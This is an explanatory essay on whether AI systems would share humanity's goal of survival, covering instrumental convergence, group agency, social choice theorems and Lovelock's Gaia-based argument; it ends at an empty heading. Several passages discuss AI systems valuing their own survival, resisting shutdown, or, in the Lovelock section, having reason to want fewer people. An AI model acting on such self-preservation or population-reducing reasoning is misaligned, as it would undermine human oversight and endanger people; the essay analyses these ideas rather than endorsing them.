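# Whether AI Systems Would Share a Human Goal of Long-Term Survival, and Whether Humanity Has a Single Goal

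## What it means to share a goal of survival

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems would come to share a human goal of long-term survival is a question in the philosophy of AI and in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing serious harm. It usually arises from an everyday assumption: humanity wants to survive, and machines clever enough to understand their situation, living on the same planet as people, would come to want the same. The assumption sounds like a single thought, but it contains three claims:

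1. Humanity has a goal.
2. That goal is long-term survival.
3. Intelligent machines would adopt it.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might agree that humanity has a goal but think it is salvation or justice, with survival only a condition for reaching it. Someone else might grant that humanity wants to survive but see no reason why a machine would care. Machines might even come to care about human survival because their makers trained them to, even if humanity as a whole has no goal for them to share.

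The AI systems in question today are mostly language models and agents built on them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers have usually trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight". Many consist of a language model connected to tools such as a web browser.

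We can say that a machine has a goal without claiming that it feels anything. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), the philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent as a system that has beliefs about its environment and desires or goals concerning it, and that can act on those goals in line with its beliefs. He leaves consciousness out of the definition and concedes that a thermostat might count as a trivial agent. A sophisticated enough robot or a suitably organised group of people could also qualify.

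### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. The distinction is old, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it prominent in discussions of AI. According to the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), he never quite defines "final goal" in his book on the subject, but the idea is that all the agent's other activity serves this goal.

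*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to fill in the form for its own sake. People do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they do care about, and they would no longer have the goal if the tax office excused them.

Survival can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that designers could build an artificial agent that places none on it. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. Such a machine might still protect itself, because it could not continue its task if it stopped running. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals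 would adopt many of the same instrumental goals. But the machine's reason to survive would depend on its task. The sand counter would presumably lose most of its reason to continue once it was confident in its total, whereas the pi calculator would never finish.

Bostrom suspects that people assume a machine would value survival for its own sake because they habitually read human motives into things that lack them. He borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that any creature would find her attractive, and forgot that attractiveness depends on the mind of the observer. The appeal of staying alive may also depend on the mind in question. Bostrom adds that an evolved alien would at least plausibly care about food, injury and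 offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them. His argument is about what is possible, and it leaves open what the machines that people actually build are like, especially those trained on human writing.

### What is supposed to survive

"Survival" has at least three meanings in this debate. Self-survival means that the agent with the goal continues to exist. Human survival means that humanity continues to exist over the long term. Planetary survival means that Earth stays habitable and its living systems persist, with or without people.

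Self-survival, human survival and planetary survival can each occur without the other two. Suppose that an AI system runs a station on the Moon with its own power supply and repair robots, and that a human settlement on Mars can feed itself. In one future, a catastrophe sterilises Earth, the Martian settlement fails, and the AI system carries on alone, so only self-survival is achieved. In another, a catastrophe sterilises Earth and a meteorite destroys the station, but the settlers on Mars have descendants for a thousand generations, so only humanity survives. In a third, a disease kills every human being on both planets and the station breaks down some decades later for lack of parts, but Earth's forests and oceans flourish, so only planetary survival is achieved.

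The three kinds of survival usually coincide, so they are easy to confuse. A claim that they will continue to coincide needs an argument. James Lovelock, for example, tried to link a machine's self-survival to planetary survival by predicting that machines will need a cool, living planet.

A person's wish to survive is different from their wish for humanity to survive. Someone who wants humanity to last another hundred thousand years wants it to continue long after their own death. Some people also give up their own lives for their children or their country.

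It is unclear what counts as the "self" of a piece of software. Bostrom points out that a program can move to other hardware or copy itself exactly, so it may have little reason to preserve any one copy or machine. He imagines populations of advanced programs that swap memories and skills until they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. In such a population, a key part of survival might be the continuity of goals. "The machine wants to survive" could therefore refer to a computer, a running process, a stored file from which engineers can start new copies, or a line of successors that pursue the same goals.

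### Wanting the same thing

Two agents can describe their goals in identical words and still be in conflict. Immanuel Kant gives the classic example in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He argues against philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone has it. If everyone acted on that desire, Kant replies, the result would be the extreme opposite of harmony, because "the will of all has not one and the same object" and each person wants his own welfare. He compares this to a pledge that King Francis I of France supposedly made about the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted the duchy of Milan, which only one of them could rule, and they fought over it.

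Francis and Charles had same-type goals, which fit the same description but aim at different things. Each wanted "Milan for me", but "me" referred to a different man. A shared goal is a single state of the world that several agents want, so that success for one is success for all. If both men had wanted Milan to be at peace, whoever ruled it, they would have had a shared goal.

Goals of the same type do not always lead to conflict. Two hikers who each want to get home alive can usually both do so, and they may help each other on the way. If a snake bites both of them and they have only one dose of antivenom, only one can succeed, even though their goals have not changed. Kant also allows that one person's private aims may happen to agree with another's, but he holds that this agreement is accidental and cannot be relied on as a law.

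Given this distinction, the claim that "machines would want to survive too" is ambiguous. It may mean that each machine wants itself to survive, which is the same type of goal as a person's wish to stay alive and might fit or conflict with what humans want. Or it may mean that machines want humanity to survive, which would be a shared goal. Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the other. If an AI system resists shutdown, that is some evidence about whether it wants to survive, but not about whether it has any interest in the future of the people trying to switch it off.

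Philosophers of action also distinguish between agents whose efforts merely fit together and agents who act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents a pair of cases from John Searle. In the first, people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In the second, the same people make the same movements as part of an outdoor dance performance. Only the dancers are acting together. In the first case, in Searle's words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, the individual acts "happen to converge on a common goal". In the stricter terms used here, each person running from the rain wants only to keep himself dry, and all of them can do so because the shelter is large enough.

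People who share a goal can still disagree about how to pursue it. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines two people who intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. Two people who want humanity to last could be in the same position if one wants to spend money on settling other planets and the other wants to spend it on preventing pandemics.

Parties can share a goal for different reasons. The encyclopedia's example is a legislature in which rival parties pass a law, each for motives the other finds unacceptable. Similarly, a person might want humanity to survive for its own sake, while a machine might want this as a means to an end, for example because people maintain the power stations it runs on. They would share this goal for as long as the machine needed people.

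### Four senses in which humanity might have a goal

List distinguishes three things that people conflate when they talk about what the electorate prefers or what Google wants: summaries of individual attitudes, attitudes that all members hold and know the others hold, and attitudes of a group that is an agent in its own right. The claim that humanity has a goal can be read in similar ways, and Yudkowsky's work adds another reading, in which the goal is what people would want under better conditions. What an AI system would have to share depends on which reading is meant.

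In the plainest sense, humanity shares a goal of survival if nearly every person has that goal. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that to say the working class was determined to resist laws against trade unions was to say that all or most workers were. Surveys can provide evidence of a shared goal in this sense if they cover many countries and ask about human survival rather than the respondent's own. Behaviour can too, especially what people give up for later generations. A more demanding sense requires common awareness, meaning that everyone has the goal, believes that everyone else has it, believes that everyone else believes this, and so on. To establish that, researchers would also have to ask people what they think others want, and people can be badly wrong about it. List cites research in which university students believed that their fellow students were more comfortable with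 heavy drinking than they were, and a survey suggesting that most white Americans in 1968 greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. The widespread belief that everyone wants humanity to survive is therefore weak evidence that everyone does.

A goal might also belong to humanity because a fair rule would derive it from people's preferences, even if many individuals do not have it. Economists call combining individual rankings into one collective ranking preference aggregation. The result depends on the rule. Suppose three people in five put the survival of humanity slightly above present comfort, while the other two put comfort far ahead. A majority vote selects survival, but a rule that averages the strength of preferences may select comfort. List recalls the political scientist William Riker's argument that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting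 procedure that generates it.

Two kinds of evidence bear on whether a group shares a goal. The first is data about preferences from votes, polls or market prices, though people sometimes misreport what they want. Under plurality voting, for example, a supporter of a hopeless third option has a motive to back the less bad of the two front-runners. List also discusses prediction markets, but they are little help on human survival because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The second kind of evidence is mathematical and concerns whether any rule for combining preferences that meets reasonable conditions of fairness produces a coherent ranking. A goal attributed to a group in this way need not move anyone to act. It may exist only as an observer's summary, and List notes that observers can draw up such a summary even for people who share only a date of birth.

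List defines a group agent as a collection of individuals whose organisation gives the group beliefs, goals and the capacity to pursue them through its members. His examples are courts, companies and especially states. The people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment are not a group agent. If humanity had survival as a goal in this sense, the evidence would be an institution that forms a common view of the dangers, settles on aims, gets its members to carry them out and corrects course when they fail to. Opinion surveys would not settle the question, because a group's goals can differ from its members' goals. The Stanford entry describes a graduate student whose physics funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race, but who cares only about a career and a mortgage. The student helps the state achieve its goal without sharing it. Conversely, billions of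 people could want humanity to survive without any organisation acting for all of them.

The remaining sense concerns what people would want after reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity and proposes that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we hoped to be, to the extent that those wishes agree.

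Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A minor, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also names two ways the extrapolation could fail for an individual: "spread", when the person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle", when they contradict one another. He does not assume that a coherent answer exists. If the extrapolation proved too chaotic, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

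Nobody can observe these wishes directly, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers can survey people, give them information and time to argue, then survey them again to see whether their answers have moved closer together. Philosophers can ask whether reasoning alone leads different minds towards the same goals. The experiments provide only limited evidence, because Yudkowsky's proposal allows for wishes that a person would recognise only after long education, and a weekend of discussion provides much less than that.

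## Whether humanity can have one goal: collective agency and the adding up of preferences

### What makes a group an agent

The most demanding way for humanity to have a goal would be for it to be an agent, as a company or a state can be. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, sets out the conditions for this. The group has to have beliefs and goals, be able to act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. A company that resolves to close a factory and also to double production there cannot do both, and nobody can predict its behaviour from its resolutions.

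Consistency is harder for groups than one might expect. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to ban a line of virus research. The members agree that they should ban it if the risk is serious and serious risks justify a ban, and that otherwise they should leave it alone. They vote on each question:

| | Is the risk serious? | Do serious risks justify a ban? | Should we ban the research? |
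|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee that adopts the majority view on each question can end up with inconsistent views, even if every member's views are consistent. For example, it might hold that a risk is serious, that serious risks justify a ban, and that there should be no ban. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

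The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* reproduces one of their cases, in which three judges must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

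List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining members' views can do all of the following: give complete and consistent answers whatever consistent views the members hold, treat the members equally, and settle each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. If the committee voted only on the two premises and derived its decision from them, it would ban research that two of its three members want to allow. It could instead take a trial vote, notice the clash and decide together what to give up. List and Pettit conclude that explaining a group's behaviour sometimes requires knowing how it is organised, as well as what most of its members think.

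Critics reply that this overlooks strategic voting. If the committee votes only on the premises, Ben can prevent the ban by pretending to think the risk is minor. The committee's official view would then be one that two of its members think is false, and we could explain this only by looking at Ben's strategy. This is a fair objection to the idea that groups have minds of their own, but on either account a crowd still needs a procedure for settling what it thinks in order to be an agent.

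### Whether humanity is one

The philosopher Toby Ord sometimes writes about humanity as though it were an agent in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the risk of human extinction. Anders Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes a passage where Ord considers "humanity itself as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time". Ord compares humanity to an adolescent gaining power but still immature, and asks whether it has virtues such as prudence and patience.

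Ord does not insist that humanity is an agent, and allows that talk of its virtues may just be a useful way to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies. His main argument against extinction, that it would destroy everything humanity could still become, does not depend on humanity being an agent. A group that literally included "all of us over all time" would fail List and Pettit's test, because the dead and the unborn cannot take part in any decision. A state also outlasts its members, but it always has living officials who act for it under known rules, and humanity has none.

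Sandberg defends the idea against the objection that history follows general laws whatever people intend, much as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on the path of any one molecule. He replies that small events sometimes change the whole. For example, the outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods meeting, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, depended on who was in the room, what ideas they had and a fair amount of chance. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity's course is fixed, but it doesn't show that humanity chose its course, because small events can also have large effects that nobody intended.

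A market may make a society prosperous even though no trader is aiming at general prosperity, and Sandberg doubts that we should credit the market with a virtue for this. Similarly, a species may survive for a very long time because each member looks after itself and its young. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years, presumably without any of them wanting the species to continue. Humanity's survival so far is therefore little evidence that survival is its goal.

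Sandberg concludes that humanity's present capacity for autonomy is "questionable" because its institutions make reflection possible but have too little control over what states do. He thinks humanity might become an autonomous agent, perhaps with AI helping to coordinate it, and he names mechanisms that have occasionally achieved global change, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

### The Montreal Protocol

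The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member state of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet List and Pettit's conditions for group agency surprisingly well. They form common beliefs through panels of experts, who inform the reviews of controls that the treaty requires at least every four years. They can settle what to do even when they fail to agree, because a two-thirds majority can then impose tighter limits on everyone for a chemical the treaty already covers. They act through national laws, a ban on trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund that helps poorer countries pay to comply.

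They can also correct mistakes. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising even though official production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had fallen again.

Nearly all of the world's states have come close to forming a group agent with a planetary aim, protecting the ozone layer. This counts against the view that humanity is simply too divided to act together. But the agent is an association of governments with no authority over nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Conditions were also unusually favourable, since relatively few firms made the ozone-depleting chemicals and substitutes were available or within reach. The same governments have had much less success with climate change, which, as Sandberg points out, nobody really wants and no individual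 could cause.

The Protocol shows that humanity can build an agent for a particular purpose, but nobody has yet built one to pursue human survival and given it the power to do so.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Humanity might still have a goal in a weaker sense if a fair rule of preference aggregation would derive one from what individuals want. The Marquis de Condorcet found a difficulty with majority voting in 1785. Suppose that humanity consists of three groups of equal size, and that they rank three priorities for the coming century:

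| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first group | Long-term safety | Present welfare | Personal liberty |
| Welfare-first group | Present welfare | Personal liberty | Long-term safety |
| Liberty-first group | Personal liberty | Long-term safety | Present welfare |

Two out of three groups prefer safety to welfare, and two out of three prefer welfare to liberty. But two out of three prefer liberty to safety, so the majority preferences form a cycle instead of the consistent ranking we might expect.

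If the groups vote on two priorities at a time and eliminate the loser, the result depends on the order of the votes. If they vote between safety and welfare first, safety wins and then loses to liberty. If they start with welfare and liberty, welfare wins and then loses to safety. The priority introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose which priority is called the "will of humanity".

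The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, first published in 1950, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. In its standard form it has five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
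- The collective order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails because it can produce circles. Awarding points for first, second and third place avoids circles, but adding or removing a third option can reverse the order of the other two. A dictatorship meets every condition except the last.

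### Agreement on survival, disagreement on its price

Humanity can still prefer survival to extinction. If the table included extinction as a fourth option and everyone ranked it last, any rule that respects unanimous preferences, as Arrow requires, would place it below the other three. The circle among safety, welfare and liberty would remain, but people survive in all three.

Even if everyone prefers survival to extinction, people can disagree about how much to give up to make survival more likely. Suppose a policy would reduce the chance of human extinction this century from 2% to 1% but would also reduce everyone's income by a tenth. Two people who both prefer survival can disagree about this policy because it only lowers the risk of extinction, and they may differ on whether that reduction is worth the lost income.

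Even then, disagreement about how much to pay need not produce a circle. Suppose people are voting only on what share of the world's income to spend on safety, and each person has a favourite share and likes other shares less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting then has a stable winner, the favourite of the person in the middle. Someone who wants to spend 1% and someone who wants to spend 10% may both be unhappy with 3%, but if 3% is the middle person's favourite, a majority will prefer it to any alternative.

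Circles can appear once people also disagree about what to give up. The safety-first group would rather lose liberty than welfare, and the liberty-first group would rather lose welfare than safety. We cannot place the three groups on a single line from cautious to reckless. Disagreements over real policies on pandemics or dangerous technologies often don't fit on one line either, because these policies can require giving up different amounts of money, privacy, freedom to do research and national independence.

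### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. In 1955, John Harsanyi, another economist, also used how people feel about risks. Suppose we give human extinction the number 0 and someone's favourite future the number 1. If this person thinks a more modest future is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the favourite and a 20% chance of extinction, the modest future gets 0.8. Economists call such numbers utilities. A person's expected utility for a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

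Harsanyi assumed that each individual prefers whatever has the higher expected utility, that the group's preferences have the same structure, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Everyone also uses the same probabilities. From this he proved that the group's utility, W, must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities (plus a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking):

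W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is that person's weight, and so on. A slightly stronger condition about unanimous preferences ensures that the weights can all be positive.

A weighted sum cannot produce circular preferences, so it is a coherent objective for a whole population. But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and different weights can reverse a ranking while still satisfying his assumptions. Suppose Dev gives a safe but austere future 0.9 and a comfortable but risky one 0.6, while Ewa gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the comfortable future scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.4. If Dev's weight is doubled, the safe future scores higher, by 2.3 to 2.1.

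It isn't clear what giving people "equal weights" means. We ran each person's scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for their favourite future, but we could just as well have run Dev's from 0 to 2, which would have had the same effect as doubling his weight. To choose between these scales, we would need to compare how much is at stake for different people, and we can't do that from their preferences about gambles. The economist Amartya Sen raised the related objection that these numbers may reflect what risks people will take but not how well off they are.

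The theorem also assumes that we know whose preferences to include in the sum, which matters a great deal for long-term survival. If only people alive today count, extinction in 500 years matters only as far as they care about it. If future people count too, their interests could outweigh those of everyone alive today by sheer numbers, and how many of them there are depends on what we decide. Harsanyi's result makes it hard to maintain that humanity can't have a coherent objective, but very many objectives are coherent, and the theorem gives no way to choose among them.

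### When people disagree about the risks

The assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities is unrealistic for dangers such as pandemics or AI. Without it, Harsanyi's result breaks down.

Suppose that a comet may hit Earth and that two people, Farid and Grace, are considering whether to build a huge underground shelter. Farid thinks there is a 90% chance that the comet will hit. He wants some part of humanity to live on, so he would value the shelter in that case, but he would hate the waste if the comet missed. Grace thinks the chance is only 10%. She would like to use the tunnels as a railway if the comet missed. If it hit, she would think it monstrous that a chosen few had saved themselves at everyone's expense. The table shows how much better or worse each of them thinks it would be to have built the shelter, on a scale that we assume is the same for both:

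| | If the comet hits | If the comet misses | Chance of a hit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | +10 | −20 | 90% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Grace | −20 | +10 | 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | | −10 at any probability |

Both want to build the shelter. But if we add up their values with equal weights, building it is worse by 10 whether the comet hits or misses, so the result is the same whatever probability the group assigns to a hit. The group must either reject a project that every member wants or stop judging projects by the sum of its members' values.

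Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. If a group combines its members' probabilities and values separately, and then maximises expected utility, it cannot always respect unanimous preferences unless it uses one member's probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem remains even if the group doesn't combine them separately. When members' probabilities and values differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must adopt one member's preferences. Under a stricter unanimity condition, even adopting one member's preferences doesn't work.

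Arguably, the group should ignore the unanimous preference for the shelter, because Farid and Grace agree only because each thinks the other is badly wrong about the comet. If they came to share an estimate, at least one of them might change sides, and at a 50% chance, both would oppose the shelter. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that weighted averages become possible again if the group must follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. This restriction seems reasonable, but it means that a group pursuing humanity's "combined" goal could refuse something that every human being had asked for.

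### An incoherent humanity or a will of humanity

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that asking AI to serve humanity's best interests is a mistake, because humanity "lacks a coherent, self-consistent objective function", meaning a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. They use Arrow's theorem to support this claim.

Much of their evidence is historical. They point to wars, colonialism and environmental destruction, and to industrial revolutions that enriched some regions while imposing terrible conditions on others. They also argue that nuclear deterrence is not evidence of a common purpose, because fear of punishment sustains it. This seems right, because two states that each hold back to avoid their own destruction have same-type goals and need not care about humanity.

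This history is good evidence that humanity does not act as one agent, but weaker evidence that no coherent objective could be derived from human preferences. A family whose members quarrel over money and each take what they can may still be able to draw up a budget that weighs everyone's wishes.

Arrow's theorem cannot fill the gap in the argument. Arrow proved that no rule using only individual rankings can meet his conditions for every possible combination of rankings. Sornette and colleagues read the theorem more broadly, as showing that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest is also fair and non-dictatorial. But the actual preferences of living people on this question might not contain a cycle, and a rule that uses more information than rankings might avoid the problem. Harsanyi's theorem describes one such rule, although people who want to use it have to choose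 the weights and find a common set of probabilities.

Sornette and colleagues also concede that there is a common objective at a "meta-level", which is that humanity should persist or prevail. This concession matters more here than their main claim. They call the objective more of a "negative constraint" than a positive one, because it rules out an outcome but gives no guidance on trade-offs. This fits the case in which all three groups rank extinction last. But avoiding extinction can be a shared goal and still leave most decisions open.

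In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) start from the opposite hope, that we can identify a "will of humanity" and get governments and AI systems to act on it. They define a person's will as their final, considered preferences across all possible futures, so far as these determine voluntary action. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's wills.

They picture it as an enormous table, which they call a Will matrix. Each row is a person, each column is a statement about the future, and each cell records how well the statement fits what that person wants. Nearly everyone would agree on some statements, such as "humans don't all die next year", but people would disagree on others, such as that Nigeria, or that China, will have the largest economy in ten years.

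People could not fill in the whole table of everyone's judgments on every statement. Konya and colleagues imagine that every human being contributes one statement and then spends every second of a year judging statements, at ten seconds each. After that year, 0.04% of the table would be complete, and the rest would take more than 30 lifetimes. Konya and colleagues hope that software could predict most of the missing judgments from a small sample of answers.

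A complete table would still not be a goal. To choose a single action, someone has to combine the rows, and Konya and colleagues openly decline to say how. The three groups from the voting example show why this matters. Suppose we record how strongly they favour each future, on a scale from 0 to 10 that means the same for everyone:

| | Long-term safety | Present welfare | Personal liberty | Extinction |
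|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first group | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Welfare-first group | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Liberty-first group | 9 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A rule that maximises the total selects safety, while one that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible selects welfare, but both rank extinction last.

Konya and colleagues suggest that deliberation can ease the problem, because Arrow's theorem takes preferences as fixed and discussion can change them. If discussion led the liberty-first group to swap its second and third choices, present welfare would beat both alternatives by two groups to one and the circle would disappear, even though each group kept its favourite. But discussion could also create a circle where there was none. Konya and colleagues also discuss Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating people's wishes. They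 treat it as a way to correct entries that rest on false beliefs, but correcting the entries would not settle how to combine the rows.

Konya and colleagues therefore carefully describe the information from which someone might construct a goal for humanity. They do not show that humanity already has one, and they do not have to, because they define its will as a set of individual wills. They and Sornette and colleagues disagree less than their language suggests. Both groups accept that people's wishes conflict and expect nearly everyone to want humanity to continue.

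Konya and colleagues expect that statements about avoiding extinction next year would "likely" find agreement across the whole population. This expectation is the part that bears most directly on survival, but neither group of researchers tests it. Next year is also a short horizon, and people might agree only because they want to stay alive themselves.

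## Lovelock's argument that machines will need a cool, living planet

James Lovelock thought that people and intelligent machines would get along even if they wanted different things, because both would need the same planet. His argument therefore doesn't depend on humanity having a single goal. Lovelock (1919–2022), a British chemist and inventor, set it out in *Novacene* (2019). The title is his name for an age in which beings far more intelligent than humans develop from today's AI. He called these beings "cyborgs", though he meant beings made entirely of engineered materials.

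Lovelock wrote that people and cyborgs would not go to war "because we need each other", in a passage that also appears in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020). His reasoning has five steps:

1. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, which tends to heat Earth.
2. Living things keep Earth cooler than it would otherwise be.
3. Electronic beings will also need a cool Earth.
4. They will therefore have a reason to preserve Earth's living system.
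5. People belong to that system, so the machines will have a reason to preserve people too.

The third step assumes that machines will want to go on existing. Lovelock expected evolution to ensure this. In a BBC Science Focus interview, *James Lovelock*, he predicted that the machines with the most descendants would succeed, as organisms do. Other writers base this assumption on instrumental convergence. If all five steps hold, a machine that cared only about its own survival would still protect the planet and the people on it in order to survive.

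### Gaia and Daisyworld

The second step comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis. According to the hypothesis, living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps conditions suitable for life. Meehan Crist, who reviewed *Novacene* for the London Review of Books, distinguishes two versions. In the weak version, life significantly influences the temperature and the make-up of the air. In the strong version, life manipulates its surroundings in order to sustain itself.

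Critics objected that a planet has no purposes. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson published Daisyworld, a computer model of an imaginary planet whose temperature stays fairly steady although nothing on it aims at that result. The planet orbits a star that gradually brightens, and only black and white daisies grow there. White daisies reflect 75% of the light that falls on them, bare ground reflects 50% and black daisies reflect 25%. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C and cannot grow below 5°C or above 40°C. Between those limits, their growth rate depends on the local temperature T:

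growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Suppose that each kind covers 20% of the planet and that the rest is bare. At the model's standard brightness, the planet's average temperature is about 27°C. White daisies keep their own patches about 5°C cooler than that, and black daisies make theirs about 5°C warmer. In each unit of time, daisies spread at their growth rate multiplied by the share of the planet that is bare, and 30% of them die:

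| | White daisies | Black daisies |
|---|---|---|
| Local temperature | 22°C | 32°C |
| Growth rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| New growth (rate × 0.6) | 60% | 42% |
| Deaths | 30% | 30% |
| Net change | +30% | +12% |
| Share of the planet afterwards | 26% | 22% |

The planet now reflects almost 51% of the light that reaches it instead of 50%, which cools it by about 1.3°C. White daisies continue to spread faster than black ones until the planet is cool enough for both to grow equally well. If it became too cold, black daisies would spread faster and warm it again.

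This only works up to a point. If the star becomes so bright that even a planet covered in white daisies is too hot, the daisies die, the bare ground absorbs more light, and the temperature jumps.

Daisyworld shows that a living planet could regulate its temperature without intending to, but not that Earth does. Watson and Lovelock chose daisies whose effects happen to stabilize the temperature. If black daisies grew best in heat and white ones in cold, the same process would make a warm planet warmer still. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Crist quotes, accepts that some effects of living things may help life continue, but regards these as "fortuitous by-products" of evolution. Watson later suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed stable. If so, any observers would find that their own planet had been stable, so Earth's long record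 of stability is poor evidence that living planets in general regulate themselves.

Lovelock's argument about machines needs only the weak version of the Gaia hypothesis, because it depends only on living things helping to cool Earth. There is good evidence that they do. *Gaia's Fever*, an excerpt from Lovelock's *Novacene*, gives the example of the white cliffs at Beachy Head in England, which consist of the shells of tiny sea organisms. The shells locked away carbon that would otherwise have been in the air as carbon dioxide, trapping heat. But if this cooling is a lucky by-product, machines would have less reason to expect it to continue.

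### How soon the heat will matter

According to Lovelock, the Sun's output has risen by 20% over the last 3.5 billion years, enough to heat Earth to about 50°C without the cooling effect of life. Standard models of the Sun put the increase nearer 30%. Either way, the Sun brightens extremely slowly, now by about 1% every 110 million years, or one part in 100 million per century. Its output varies about 100,000 times as much as that during the 11-year sunspot cycle.

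Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the Sun would become too hot for life in "several hundred million years". This timescale fits badly with his other predictions. Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who edited *Novacene*, reports in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock expected the whole Novacene to last about a century. Lovelock also thought that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, 100 million years would feel like a trillion. Lovelock himself conceded to the science writer Corey Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that cyborgs "may not worry" about such a distant future.

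Lovelock's better reason for urgency was the risk of accidents. An asteroid or an enormous volcanic eruption could damage the living system so badly that it stopped removing enough carbon dioxide. He thought Earth might recover from this if it were cool to begin with, but not if it were already warm. Because these disasters could happen at any time, a cautious machine would have some reason to keep the planet cool now.

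But over the next few centuries, the main source of extra heat is people. A Sun that was 1% brighter would add about 2.4 watts to each square metre of Earth's surface, on average. Human activity since 1750 has had a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, which the Sun would take more than 100 million years to match. When Powell pointed out that humans were not keeping the planet stable, Lovelock agreed and said that part of the problem was that "there's just too many of us". A machine that wanted a cool Earth would at least want people to burn less coal. It might also agree with Lovelock, and could then have a reason to want fewer people.

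### How much heat machines can stand

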